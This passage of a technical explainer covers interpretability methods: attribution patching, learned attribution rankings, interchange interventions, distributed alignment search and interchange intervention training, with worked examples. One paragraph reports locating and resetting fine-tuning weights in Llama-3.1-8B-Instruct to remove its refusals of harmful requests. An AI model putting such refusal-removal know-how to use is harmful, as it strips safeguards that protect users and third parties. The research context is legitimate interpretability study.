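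Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the method to look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular task. They scored every connection between components and kept the highest-scoring ones. On two of three tasks, this recovered previously identified circuits better than ACDC, an automated method that tests connections with real interventions.

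Attribution patching's estimates were poor on the task where Syed and colleagues compared them with real interventions. The R² was only 0.27, and the fitted line suggested that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. A method can still produce a useful shortlist if the important connections mostly score higher than the rest. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits they treated as correct were also imperfect. They recommend using attribution patching to discard most connections and then testing the remaining ones with interventions.

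Later researchers have tried to improve these estimates. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. First, attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token position draws on the others, can saturate, which creates another flat region. The improved method recalculates this step exactly. Second, large positive and negative effects can cancel out, and randomly dropping parts of the backward pass helps to expose them. A different approach averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does.

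*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of attribution patching's error to how the rest of the network responds to the swap. Attribution patching assumes that this response is linear, so the paper adds a term for its curvature. Suppose the output is a² and a swap raises a from 1 to 2. The output rises by 3, but attribution patching predicts a rise of 2 because the gradient at a = 1 is 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which makes the estimate exact.

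The researcher can trust the original estimate when the ratio of the correction to that estimate, here 0.5, is small, and apply the correction when it is large. The correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that makes the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Correcting only for the curvature at the component gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The single-step version wouldn't help with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, since the curvature and the gradient are both zero there.

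### Learning the scores

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to learn the scores themselves. It looks for a ranking of components such that, for any k, keeping the top k and replacing the rest with their values from a source input preserves the model's answer as well as possible. Each chosen set contains all the smaller ones, like the Russian dolls in the title.

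Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. With three components scoring 2, 0 and −2, the weights would be about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. The method then mixes each component's own activation with the one from the source input, and a higher weight preserves more of the component's own. If the mixture worsens the model's answer to the base input, gradient descent adjusts the scores. Because many components change at once, training can pick up interactions that swapping one component at a time would miss. Testing every combination of n components separately would take 2ⁿ runs.

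After one step of simple gradient descent, the method's expected scores match a version of integrated gradients, up to a constant shift. Further training lets the scores move away from it. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method because it learns an order, not shares of a total, and directly optimises a task that the researcher has defined, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

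Matryoshka attribution leads the circuit-finding leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark lets only the top-ranked components keep their own activations and measures how strongly the model's output favours the right answer, relative to the full model. It averages this over sets of different sizes, so a ranking that reproduced the full model's preference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the reduced models favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, and the method was trained to maximise this preference.

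Arora and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a second measure, which counts how often the reduced model still scores the right answer above the alternative and gives more weight to small sets. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution beats integrated gradients for some kinds of component and is close behind for others, so its advantage is real but smaller than it appears on the leaderboard.

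Researchers also applied Matryoshka attribution to weights, to find which changes from fine-tuning cause Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests. They ranked the weights by how responsible they were for refusal, then reset the top 1% to their values before fine-tuning. This raised the model's score on a test of harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on a set of maths problems fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. When they chose the 1% with a sampled version of integrated gradients instead, harmful compliance rose only to 59.5. The model's score for following instructions fell from 74.7 to 47.5 with integrated gradients, but only to 71.7 with Matryoshka attribution.

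## Swapping activations to test a causal hypothesis

The weights that Matryoshka attribution identified in Llama mattered for refusal, but their ranks don't show how the model computes whether to refuse. To study that computation, researchers can write a guess as a small program and check it against the network by swapping activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher starts with an algorithm and then looks for it in the activations.

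### From a single swap to a score

The swap at L3 in the addition network tested one prediction on one pair of inputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the definitions that make such swaps a systematic test.

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. The researcher's hypothesis is a much smaller causal model, called the high-level causal model. For the addition network, it has two intermediate variables, S = x + y and w = z, and its output is S + w.

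An interchange intervention uses a base input b and a source input s. A model M processes b with a variable V fixed at the value V takes when M processes s. II(M, s, V)(b) denotes the resulting output, where M can be the network or the high-level model.

An alignment pairs each variable V of the high-level model with a part Π(V) of the network. It also includes a translation, τ, from the network's values to those of the high-level model. For instance, if the network outputs a score and the high-level model outputs true or false, τ might map every positive score to "true".

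The high-level model A is a causal abstraction of the network N under this alignment if, for every input x and every aligned intervention that sets I to i,

τ(N_{I←i}(x)) = A_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, they translate the input and the intervention first, then run the high-level model. Both routes must give the same answer.

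Networks trained on complicated tasks rarely meet this standard, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the two outputs match. With n inputs and one variable,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [τ(II(N, s, Π(V))(b)) = II(A, τ(s), V)(τ(b))]

The square bracket counts as 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise.

In practice, the researcher writes the high-level model, computes its output after each swap, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and counts the matches. Suppose x, y and z are single digits. There are then 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base (x, y, z) and source (x′, y′, z′), few enough to test them all. After a swap of S, the high-level model always outputs x′ + y′ + z. The network's output depends on which unit the researcher has aligned with S:

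| Unit aligned with S | Network's output after the swap | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | x + y + z′ | 5.5% |
| L2 | x + y + z | 6.7% |
| L3 | x′ + y′ + z | 100% |

A probe predicts x + y perfectly from both L2 and L3, but only L3 has a high IIA. L2's few matches come from pairs whose first two digits happen to have the same sum. Chance matches are much more common on tasks with only two possible answers, where an IIA of 50% may be no better than chance.

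### Flowers, plants and "not"

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) applied an early version of this method to natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies how a premise and a hypothesis are related.

The MoNLI dataset tests how entailment interacts with negation. Flowers are plants, so "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants". Adding "not" reverses the direction, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". Each of the 2,678 examples is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, with a more general word in one sentence and a more specific word in the other. Each pair is labeled either entailment or neutral.

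The high-level model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words. If the sentences contain "not", it outputs the reverse of this relation. Otherwise it outputs the relation unchanged.

A BERT model trained on ordinary inference data correctly classified 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it, so it evidently ignored the negation. After further training on negated examples, it scored 90.0% on negated examples with words it had not seen in that training. It might have learned to compute the relation and then reverse it, but test scores alone can't show that.

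Probes didn't settle the matter either, because they found the relation at 34 of the 36 locations the researchers considered. Swaps test a more specific prediction. Copying in a vector that holds the opposite relation should reverse BERT's answer, and copying in one that holds the same relation should leave it unchanged. The researchers tested this by swapping the layer 3 vector for the replaced word in the hypothesis between every pair of examples, about seven million swaps in total.

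They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap matched the high-level model. The largest group had 98 examples. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But swaps within the largest group make up only about 0.1% of all the swaps, and its examples contain only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, such as "flowers". Larger groups may exist, since the search was quick and covered only one location.

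### Bread, stale bread and natural logic

In 2021, Potts and his co-authors applied the method to sentences with more internal structure, from the Multiply Quantified NLI dataset (MQNLI). These sentences contain two quantifiers, such as "every" and "no", and may also contain adjectives, an adverb and negation. In an example from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the premise is "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and the hypothesis is "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The label is contradiction, because "does not eat some bread" here means that the baker eats none.

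A program can find this label by comparing matching parts of the two sentences and working upwards. "Stale bread" entails "bread", so "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". The hypothesis negates "eats some bread", so no baker can fit both descriptions. The premise is about every baker, including the angry ones, so the sentences contradict each other. Logicians call this reasoning natural logic, and a program of this kind labelled every example in the dataset.

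To test whether BERT also compares "stale bread" with "bread", the researcher replaces the relation between them with one from a source input. That relation might run the other way, with "idea" in the premise and "odd idea" in the hypothesis. Inserting it into the high-level model is like comparing "every baker happily eats some bread" with "some angry baker does not eat some stale bread". Both sentences can be true and neither entails the other, so the high-level model's output changes from contradiction to neutral. The researcher then copies the corresponding vector from BERT's run on the source input into its run on the original input, and checks whether BERT's answer also changes to neutral.

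BERT reached 88.50% on the test set of the hardest version of MQNLI, in which the training data contain only the minimum that a simple symbolic model would need. A bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46.32%. Without extra training examples that labelled the relations between parts of sentences, BERT reached only 54.51%. These examples taught BERT the relations the researchers were looking for, but not where to store them or whether to use them for whole sentences.

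They sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and tested each relation in a separate high-level model. As with MoNLI, they looked for groups in which every swap matched. The table shows the largest group at the best location for some of the relations, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples:

| Relation between | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases ("stale bread", "bread") | 38.3 | 0.7 |
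| Negations | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Object adjectives | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Subject quantifiers | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Verb phrases | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Subject nouns | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The evidence is strongest for the object noun phrase. On 383 examples, BERT's layer 4 vector at the premise's object adjective plays the role of this relation. For a semanticist, this partly answers the question about "the puppy", since BERT seems to build and use an intermediate result for a phrase. But the evidence for subject noun phrases is much weaker. And because each relation had its own test, the results don't show that BERT carries out the whole natural-logic program.

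It is also uncertain exactly which words go into the intermediate result. Potts and his co-authors tried adding words to the object noun phrase and removing words from it. None of these alternatives did better, but adding the premise's subject noun gave a group of 372 examples, only 11 fewer than the unchanged phrase did.

These percentages understate how often swaps worked, because a group can't contain any mismatched pairs. A group of 383 contains about 15% of the million pairs, and many of the other pairs may match too. The same researchers later trained BERT on such swaps to bring it closer to natural logic.

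### When a variable is spread over many neurons

The MoNLI and MQNLI experiments swapped whole vectors. A vector may represent several variables, so swapping all of it can disturb parts of the computation that should stay the same. Swapping individual neurons doesn't solve this if each variable is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps to represent several variables.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons:

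h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20°

h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right, but neither neuron holds p or q by itself. Suppose the researcher wants to copy p from a source with p = 1 and q = 1 into a base with p = 0 and q = 1:

| | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
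| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with p from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The base's output should change to "true", because both p and q are now 1. Swapping h₁ doesn't change it. In the last row, the researcher instead swaps the rotated coordinate h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20°, which equals p exactly, then keeps the perpendicular coordinate, which equals q, and rotates back.

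In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Emneby and colleagues used to find the birth-year direction in Llama, learns it from swaps. It multiplies the base and source vectors by a rotation matrix R, replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back:

h* = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R·h_source, other coordinates of R·h_base)

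The network continues its run from h*. If its output differs from the high-level model's, gradient descent adjusts R while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose the location and k, the number of coordinates to swap.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. For example, A, A, B, B is true because both pairs match, while A, B, C, C is false because only one does. The network solved the task perfectly. The high-level model decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%. A search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and converting the DAS solution to the nearest alignment with individual neurons gave 73%.

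DAS also reached 100% on a BERT model trained on MoNLI, with one variable for the relation between the two words and another for negation. But these scores are probably somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to learn the rotation.

Even a perfect score did not show what the representations contained. When Geiger and colleagues used DAS again to examine BERT's representation of the relation between two words, they could separate out the identity of the premise word with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT had apparently stored the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. In the equality network, the same test gave about 51%, no better than guessing. That network seems to store whether the objects match, independently of what the objects are.

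### How Alpaca checks a price

DAS has to run again for every value of k, which would take too long with the thousands of activations in a large model's vectors. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS in *Interpretability at Scale*, which also learns the number of coordinates. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to mix in, and training gradually pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

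They used it to study Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with seven billion parameters that Stanford had trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave Alpaca a price and two limits, and asked it to answer "yes" only if the price was between them. It got 85% right. The researchers compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's correct answers could not distinguish between them:

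| What the intermediate variables hold | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| Both limits, stored as one interval | 72% | about 60% |

Suppose the base has a price of $5 with limits of $2 and $6, and the source has a price of $3 with limits of $4 and $8. The source's price is not above its lower limit, so copying the result of that check into the base should change the base's answer from "yes" to "no". Alpaca's answers usually changed as predicted, which supports the first two high-level models. These are compatible because the first leaves out one of the two checks in the second.

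Each row of the table gives the best result across three training runs and many combinations of layer and token position. Such a search can produce a good score by luck, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether the alignments still worked in new settings. An alignment learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 94%. The same alignment had an IIA of 95% with limits of $2.51 and $5.51, without retraining. The IIA of the model with both checks fell only from 86% to 83% when they added irrelevant text to the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

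This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the price against the limits, but only within this task and among these four candidates. A low score would have been harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues point out, Boundless DAS can miss variables that a network represents in a highly non-linear way, and researchers can only test the high-level models they think of.

### Swaps through a dormant pathway

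*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can have exactly the predicted effect without using the network's normal pathway. To illustrate this, suppose the addition network has a fourth unit, L4, which is 0 on every input but has a weight of 2 in the output.

Now suppose DAS aligns the partial sum with a direction made up equally of L2 and L4. The base is 1, 3, 5 and the source is 4, 5, 6. L2 differs by 5 between the two runs and L4 doesn't differ at all. Swapping along the shared direction splits this difference evenly, adding 2.5 to each unit:

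| Unit | Value before the swap | Value after the swap | Weight | Contribution after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| L2 | 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| L3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| L4 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |

The output changes from 9 to 14, as the high-level model predicts. The output also matches the prediction for every other pair of inputs, so this alignment has an IIA of 100%. But L3, which normally supplies the partial sum, hasn't changed. The swap takes the sum from L2, which has no effect on the output, and passes it through L4, which is never active in an ordinary run.

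Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They reported examples in language models completing sentences with the right name, as in the "Mary and John" prompts, and recalling facts. They didn't reject subspace swaps altogether. In one case they described, an earlier analysis of the model's circuit supported the subspace they had found.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. A simpler network for "p and q" shows how that could happen. Let h₁ = p and h₂ = q, and let the network output "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.5. With a base of p = 0, q = 1 and a source of p = 1, q = 0, swapping h₁ correctly changes the output from "false" to "true".

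But h₁ can also be written as ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₁ − h₂). The sum affects the output but is 1 on both inputs, so it looks dormant. The difference changes between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, so it looks disconnected. By this reasoning, swapping h₁ would be an illusion, even though h₁ holds p by design. The reply also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they trained and evaluated their alignments.

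The reply shows that researchers can't dismiss a direction just because it splits into a dormant part and a disconnected part on some inputs. But the problem with L4 remains, because L4 never varies, whereas h₁ + h₂ does on other inputs. Researchers therefore need to check whether the activations that carry a swap's effect also vary in ordinary runs. They can't use IIA for this, since L3 and the false direction both score 100%.

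### When the alignment does the computing

A more general objection is that researchers can align almost any network with almost any algorithm if the alignment function can be arbitrarily complex, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS originally used rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, describes DAS with any learnable invertible function.

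Their proof rests mainly on two premises. Every input must produce a different vector at the chosen layer, so that the vector identifies the input. The rest of the network must also be able to produce every possible output, given the right vector at that layer. Both are plausible for large networks, whose vectors contain thousands of numbers that can vary continuously.

Suppose a researcher wants to find x + y in a network that never computes it. Because each vector identifies its input, a complicated enough alignment can recover x and y, add them, and output the sum as a coordinate. After a swap, it can convert the new coordinates into a vector that makes the network output whatever the algorithm predicts. The IIA is then perfect even though the alignment, not the network, did the addition. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on the name-completion task using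 language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

Researchers face the same trade-off with probes, and Tiago Pimentel, who argued for using the most complex ones, also co-wrote this paper.

One reply is to restrict the alignment to rotations, which can only choose directions in the existing vector and so can't carry out arbitrary computations. This makes a high IIA more informative, but only by assuming that networks store variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues object that causal abstraction doesn't justify this assumption or determine how complex the alignment may be. Even rotations can exploit random structure if there is enough of it. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise IIA in small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

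Another reply is to require the alignment to generalise. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA model with random weights and got IIAs of up to 69%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. The IIA fell to 0% in all their tests in new settings, and when they applied the alignment to a second random model. Alpaca's alignments passed the same tests.

That control used rotations, so it doesn't show what would happen with more flexible alignments. A more flexible alignment would probably fail on new inputs if it had memorised its training examples, but it might pass if it had learned the algorithm itself. Testing on new inputs is therefore most convincing when the alignment is also simple.

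### Which claims a swap supports

Researchers can also go wrong by describing a successful swap too strongly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, match claims to evidence using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. They use refusal as an example:

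| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is readable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt | A claim about that prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

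Joshi and colleagues place swaps on the second rung and argue that counterfactual claims mostly can't be verified without further supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about particular activations. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, a researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and see exactly what would have happened. It is much harder to tell whether the change altered only the model's representation of the intended concept, such as the harmfulness of a request.

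Their warning about wording is more persuasive. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A common mismatch was to conclude from a swap that a component "encodes" a concept or is "the" circuit for a behaviour. They judged a claim's strength partly by its verbs, so some of these mismatches may reflect the field's usual phrasing rather than mistaken conclusions.

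Joshi and colleagues also stress that a component can be sufficient to change a behaviour without being necessary for it, and they recommend testing for both. In the modified addition network, swapping along the direction made up of L2 and L4 is sufficient to replace the partial sum. But setting both units to zero leaves every answer unchanged, while setting L3 to zero removes the partial sum from the output. The necessity test therefore reveals the false pathway that IIA did not detect.

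## Training a network to match a causal model

The swaps described so far did not change the network's weights. When the network's output differed from the high-level model's, the researcher recorded a mismatch and perhaps tried another alignment. The researcher could instead keep the alignment and train the network until the two outputs agree. Geiger (2023), in *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models*, calls these two uses of causal abstraction the analysis mode and the training mode.

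Unit L2 in the addition network shows how a failed swap can guide training. L2 holds x + y, but its weight in the output is 0. Suppose a developer wants the network to use L2 for the partial sum. With 1, 3, 5 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, copying L2's value into the base should give 14, but the network still outputs 9. Gradient descent can reduce this error by raising L2's weight. If that were the only change, ordinary sums would come out too high, because L3 already supplies the partial sum. So the developer trains on ordinary runs as well. With w₂ and w₃ as the weights of L2 and L3, the two requirements are

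5 + 4w₂ + 4w₃ = 9 (ordinary run)

5 + 9w₂ + 4w₃ = 14 (swap at L2)

Subtracting the first from the second gives w₂ = 1, and then w₃ = 0. Training on both kinds of run therefore moves the weight from L3 to L2.

### The loss

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced this method as interchange intervention training (IIT). Each training step uses a base input, a source input and a variable V of the high-level model. The high-level model runs on the base input with V set to the value it takes on the source input, and the output becomes the target. The network then runs on the base input, with the part aligned to V set to the value it takes on the source input. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between its output and the target.

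In the notation used earlier for swaps, with A for the high-level model and N for the network, the loss is

L = Σ_b Σ_s Loss( II(A, s, V)(b), II(N, s, Π(V))(b) )

The training loss is close to the formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but replaces the count of matches with a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. The original experiments used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers that take several kinds of input, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions.

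If the base and source inputs are identical, the swap has no effect and the term is the ordinary training loss. Random pairs are rarely identical, so researchers usually add the ordinary loss separately.

### Right on four inputs, wrong on six swaps

The paper illustrates IIT with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

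h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is greater than zero, and it gets all four inputs right:

| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The high-level model stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. The alignment pairs the first variable with h₁ and the second with h₂. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and either variable can be swapped, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network's output matches the high-level model's on 26 of them, for an IIA of 81.25%.

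If the base is "false, true" and the source is "true, false", swapping the first variable makes p true in the high-level model. Since q is already true, the output is "true". In the network, the same swap changes h₁ to 0.45 and leaves h₂ at 0.5. The result is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false".

The swap fails because each unit also responds slightly to the other unit's input. When p and q are both true, these two extra responses add 0.05 each and raise the total from 0.95 to 1.05, just above the threshold. The swap removes both. The mirror-image swap of h₂ fails in the same way. In the other four failures, the swap removes only one of the extra responses and the result is exactly zero, which counts as "false".

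One IIT update on the failed swap is enough to repair the network. The published weights match a single step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and the logistic loss, which converts the output into a probability of "true". An output of −0.05 corresponds to a probability of 0.4875, which is 0.5125 short of the target. Each parameter therefore rises by 0.1 × 0.5125, or about 0.051, times the value it multiplied during the swap:

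| Parameter | Value it multiplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of p in h₁ | 1 (source) | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| Weight of q in h₁ | 0 (source) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight of p in h₂ | 0 (base) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight of q in h₂ | 1 (base) | 0.5 | 0.5512 |
| Weight of h₁ in the output | 0.45 | 1 | 1.0231 |
| Weight of h₂ in the output | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0256 |
| Bias | 1 | −1 | −0.9488 |

The same swap now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488, which is about 0.13, so the answer is "true". The other five failures are also gone, and the network still gets all four ordinary inputs right.

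### Why the gradient reaches both runs

The table also shows where the gradient goes. The value of h₁ came from the source, so the gradient for its weights has to use the source input, in which p is true. Using the base input, in which only q is true, would have raised the weight of q in h₁ and worsened the original problem, which was that h₁ responded to the wrong input.

In this network, each input weight affects the swapped output through only one of the two runs. In larger networks, the layers below the swap process both inputs with the same weights. Suppose each hidden unit multiplies its input by the same weight a, and the output is the sum of the two units. If the base input is (2, 3) and the first unit's value comes from a source input whose first number is 5, the output is 5a + 3a. The gradient for a is 8, with 5 from the source run and 3 from the base run. A researcher who treated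 the copied value as a constant would get a gradient of only 3. The network could then learn to use the copied value, but the swap would not train it to compute a better one.

The failed swap put the conjunction network in a state that no ordinary input produces, since h₁ is never 0.45 when h₂ is 0.5. IIT therefore trains the network partly on states it may never reach in use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* tests an extra loss that could limit this by pulling the swapped vector towards the average of the ordinary vectors with the same variable values. In the conjunction network, p and q are both true after the swap, so the target would be the values for "true, true", 0.50 and 0.55. The study applied the loss to Boundless DAS, which trains the alignment and leaves the network unchanged.

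### What a loss of zero guarantees

If the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. This follows because no term of the loss can be negative, so every term must be zero if the sum is. As long as the loss function is zero only when the two outputs agree, the network matches the high-level model for every base and source, which is the definition of causal abstraction for that variable.

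A network can satisfy causal abstraction without reaching zero loss. The repaired conjunction network passes all 32 swaps, but its loss on the swap used for training only fell from about 0.72 to 0.63. The network assigns the right answer there a probability of just 53%, and the loss would keep falling if that probability rose. Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero in a network with finite outputs, so if causal abstraction required zero loss, no network trained this way would achieve it.

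But this also means the guarantee never strictly applies to such a network, so researchers still have to measure IIA after training. The guarantee covers only one variable at a time, with the others treated as part of the rest of the high-level model, so it doesn't extend to swapping several variables at once.

IIA also doesn't test units outside the alignment. Suppose the addition network had two more units, holding x and −x, each with a weight of 1 in the output. They cancel out in every ordinary run and in every swap at L3, so IIA stays at 100%. But swapping either of them alone changes the answer. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in small transformers that they trained with IIT to follow known programs. The transformers had an IIA of 100% on validation data, yet swapping parts that had no role in the program often changed the output.

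Gupta and colleagues' solution, Strict IIT, also swaps unaligned parts during training and penalises the network if its answer to the base input changes. In the resulting transformers, swapping these parts had little effect, but setting them to zero still had an effect. Gupta and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the match to the program is not entirely faithful, although many researchers consider the zeroing test unreliable.

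Training may also fail to produce a working network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used Strict IIT on 30 more small programs. For 21 of them, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs.

### Three ways to use the same causal model

The 2022 experiments tested whether IIT improves networks' task performance by comparing it with standard training and with two other ways of using the high-level model.

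Multi-task training attaches a linear classifier to the aligned part of the network and trains it to predict the variable. This training also updates the network's own weights, which ordinary probing leaves fixed, so the network's representations change until the variable is easy to read from them. The objective doesn't require later layers to use the variable, as L2 showed.

Data augmentation builds new training inputs by splicing together parts of existing ones and labels them with the high-level model, without intervening on the network's activations.

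All three methods use knowledge from the high-level model, so comparing them with each other shows how best to use that knowledge. Finding out whether it helps at all requires a comparison with standard training.

The simplest of the three tasks was MNIST Pointer-Value Retrieval (MNIST-PVR). Each input is a square of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training data left out certain digits in certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, and the test measured whether an image-recognition network could answer correctly when those digits appeared there.

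| Training | Test accuracy | IIA on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| IIT without typed variables | 0.09 | 16.88 |

The last row explains much of this result. Typed variables are variables of the same kind, here digits, so a swap can copy a digit from one position to another. A 2 from the bottom left can then supply the activations for the top right, where no training image has a 2. Without typing, a swap copies only from top right to top right, so it can't supply a 2 there. Data augmentation also creates the missing combinations, by moving pieces of the images. Both methods therefore seem to have succeeded mainly because they showed the network those combinations. IIT's advantage over augmentation was three points.

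### Small cylinders and targets to the southwest

ReaSCAN is a harder test of systematic generalisation. The network receives a grid with several objects and a command such as "push the small red circle hesitantly", and has to produce the sequence of actions that carries it out. An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence is right.

The high-level model reads the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target on the grid, works out how far away it is horizontally and vertically, and writes the action sequence. The network has an LSTM to encode the command, a convolutional network to encode the grid, and another LSTM to produce the actions. The researchers aligned five of the high-level model's variables with parts of the network. They divided the 75 numbers that represent the command at the noun into three blocks of 25 for size, colour and shape, and the 100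 numbers that start the action sequence into two halves, one for each distance.

They trained the network without certain combinations and tested it on these:

- **Novel colour:** the training commands mention yellow circles and red squares, but never yellow squares.
- **Novel size:** the training commands mention big cylinders and small squares, but never small cylinders.
- **Novel direction:** the target is never southwest of the agent during training. Reaching it there takes three left turns, because the agent starts facing east.
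- **Novel length:** training sequences have at most 10 actions, while test sequences have 11 to 13.

The first number in each cell is the percentage of correct sequences, averaged over three training runs. The second is the percentage of swaps on which the network produced exactly the sequence the high-level model predicted.

| Training | Novel colour | Novel size | Novel direction | Novel length |
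|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 / 44.26 | 41.67 / 35.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.72 / 0.30 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 / 68.42 | 39.46 / 45.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9.05 / 0.19 |
| IIT | 74.12 / 70.63 | 65.65 / 65.18 | 0.26 / 5.24 | 10.20 / 4.75 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 / 70.73 | 74.84 / 75.34 | 14.72 / 11.79 | 25.82 / 8.49 |

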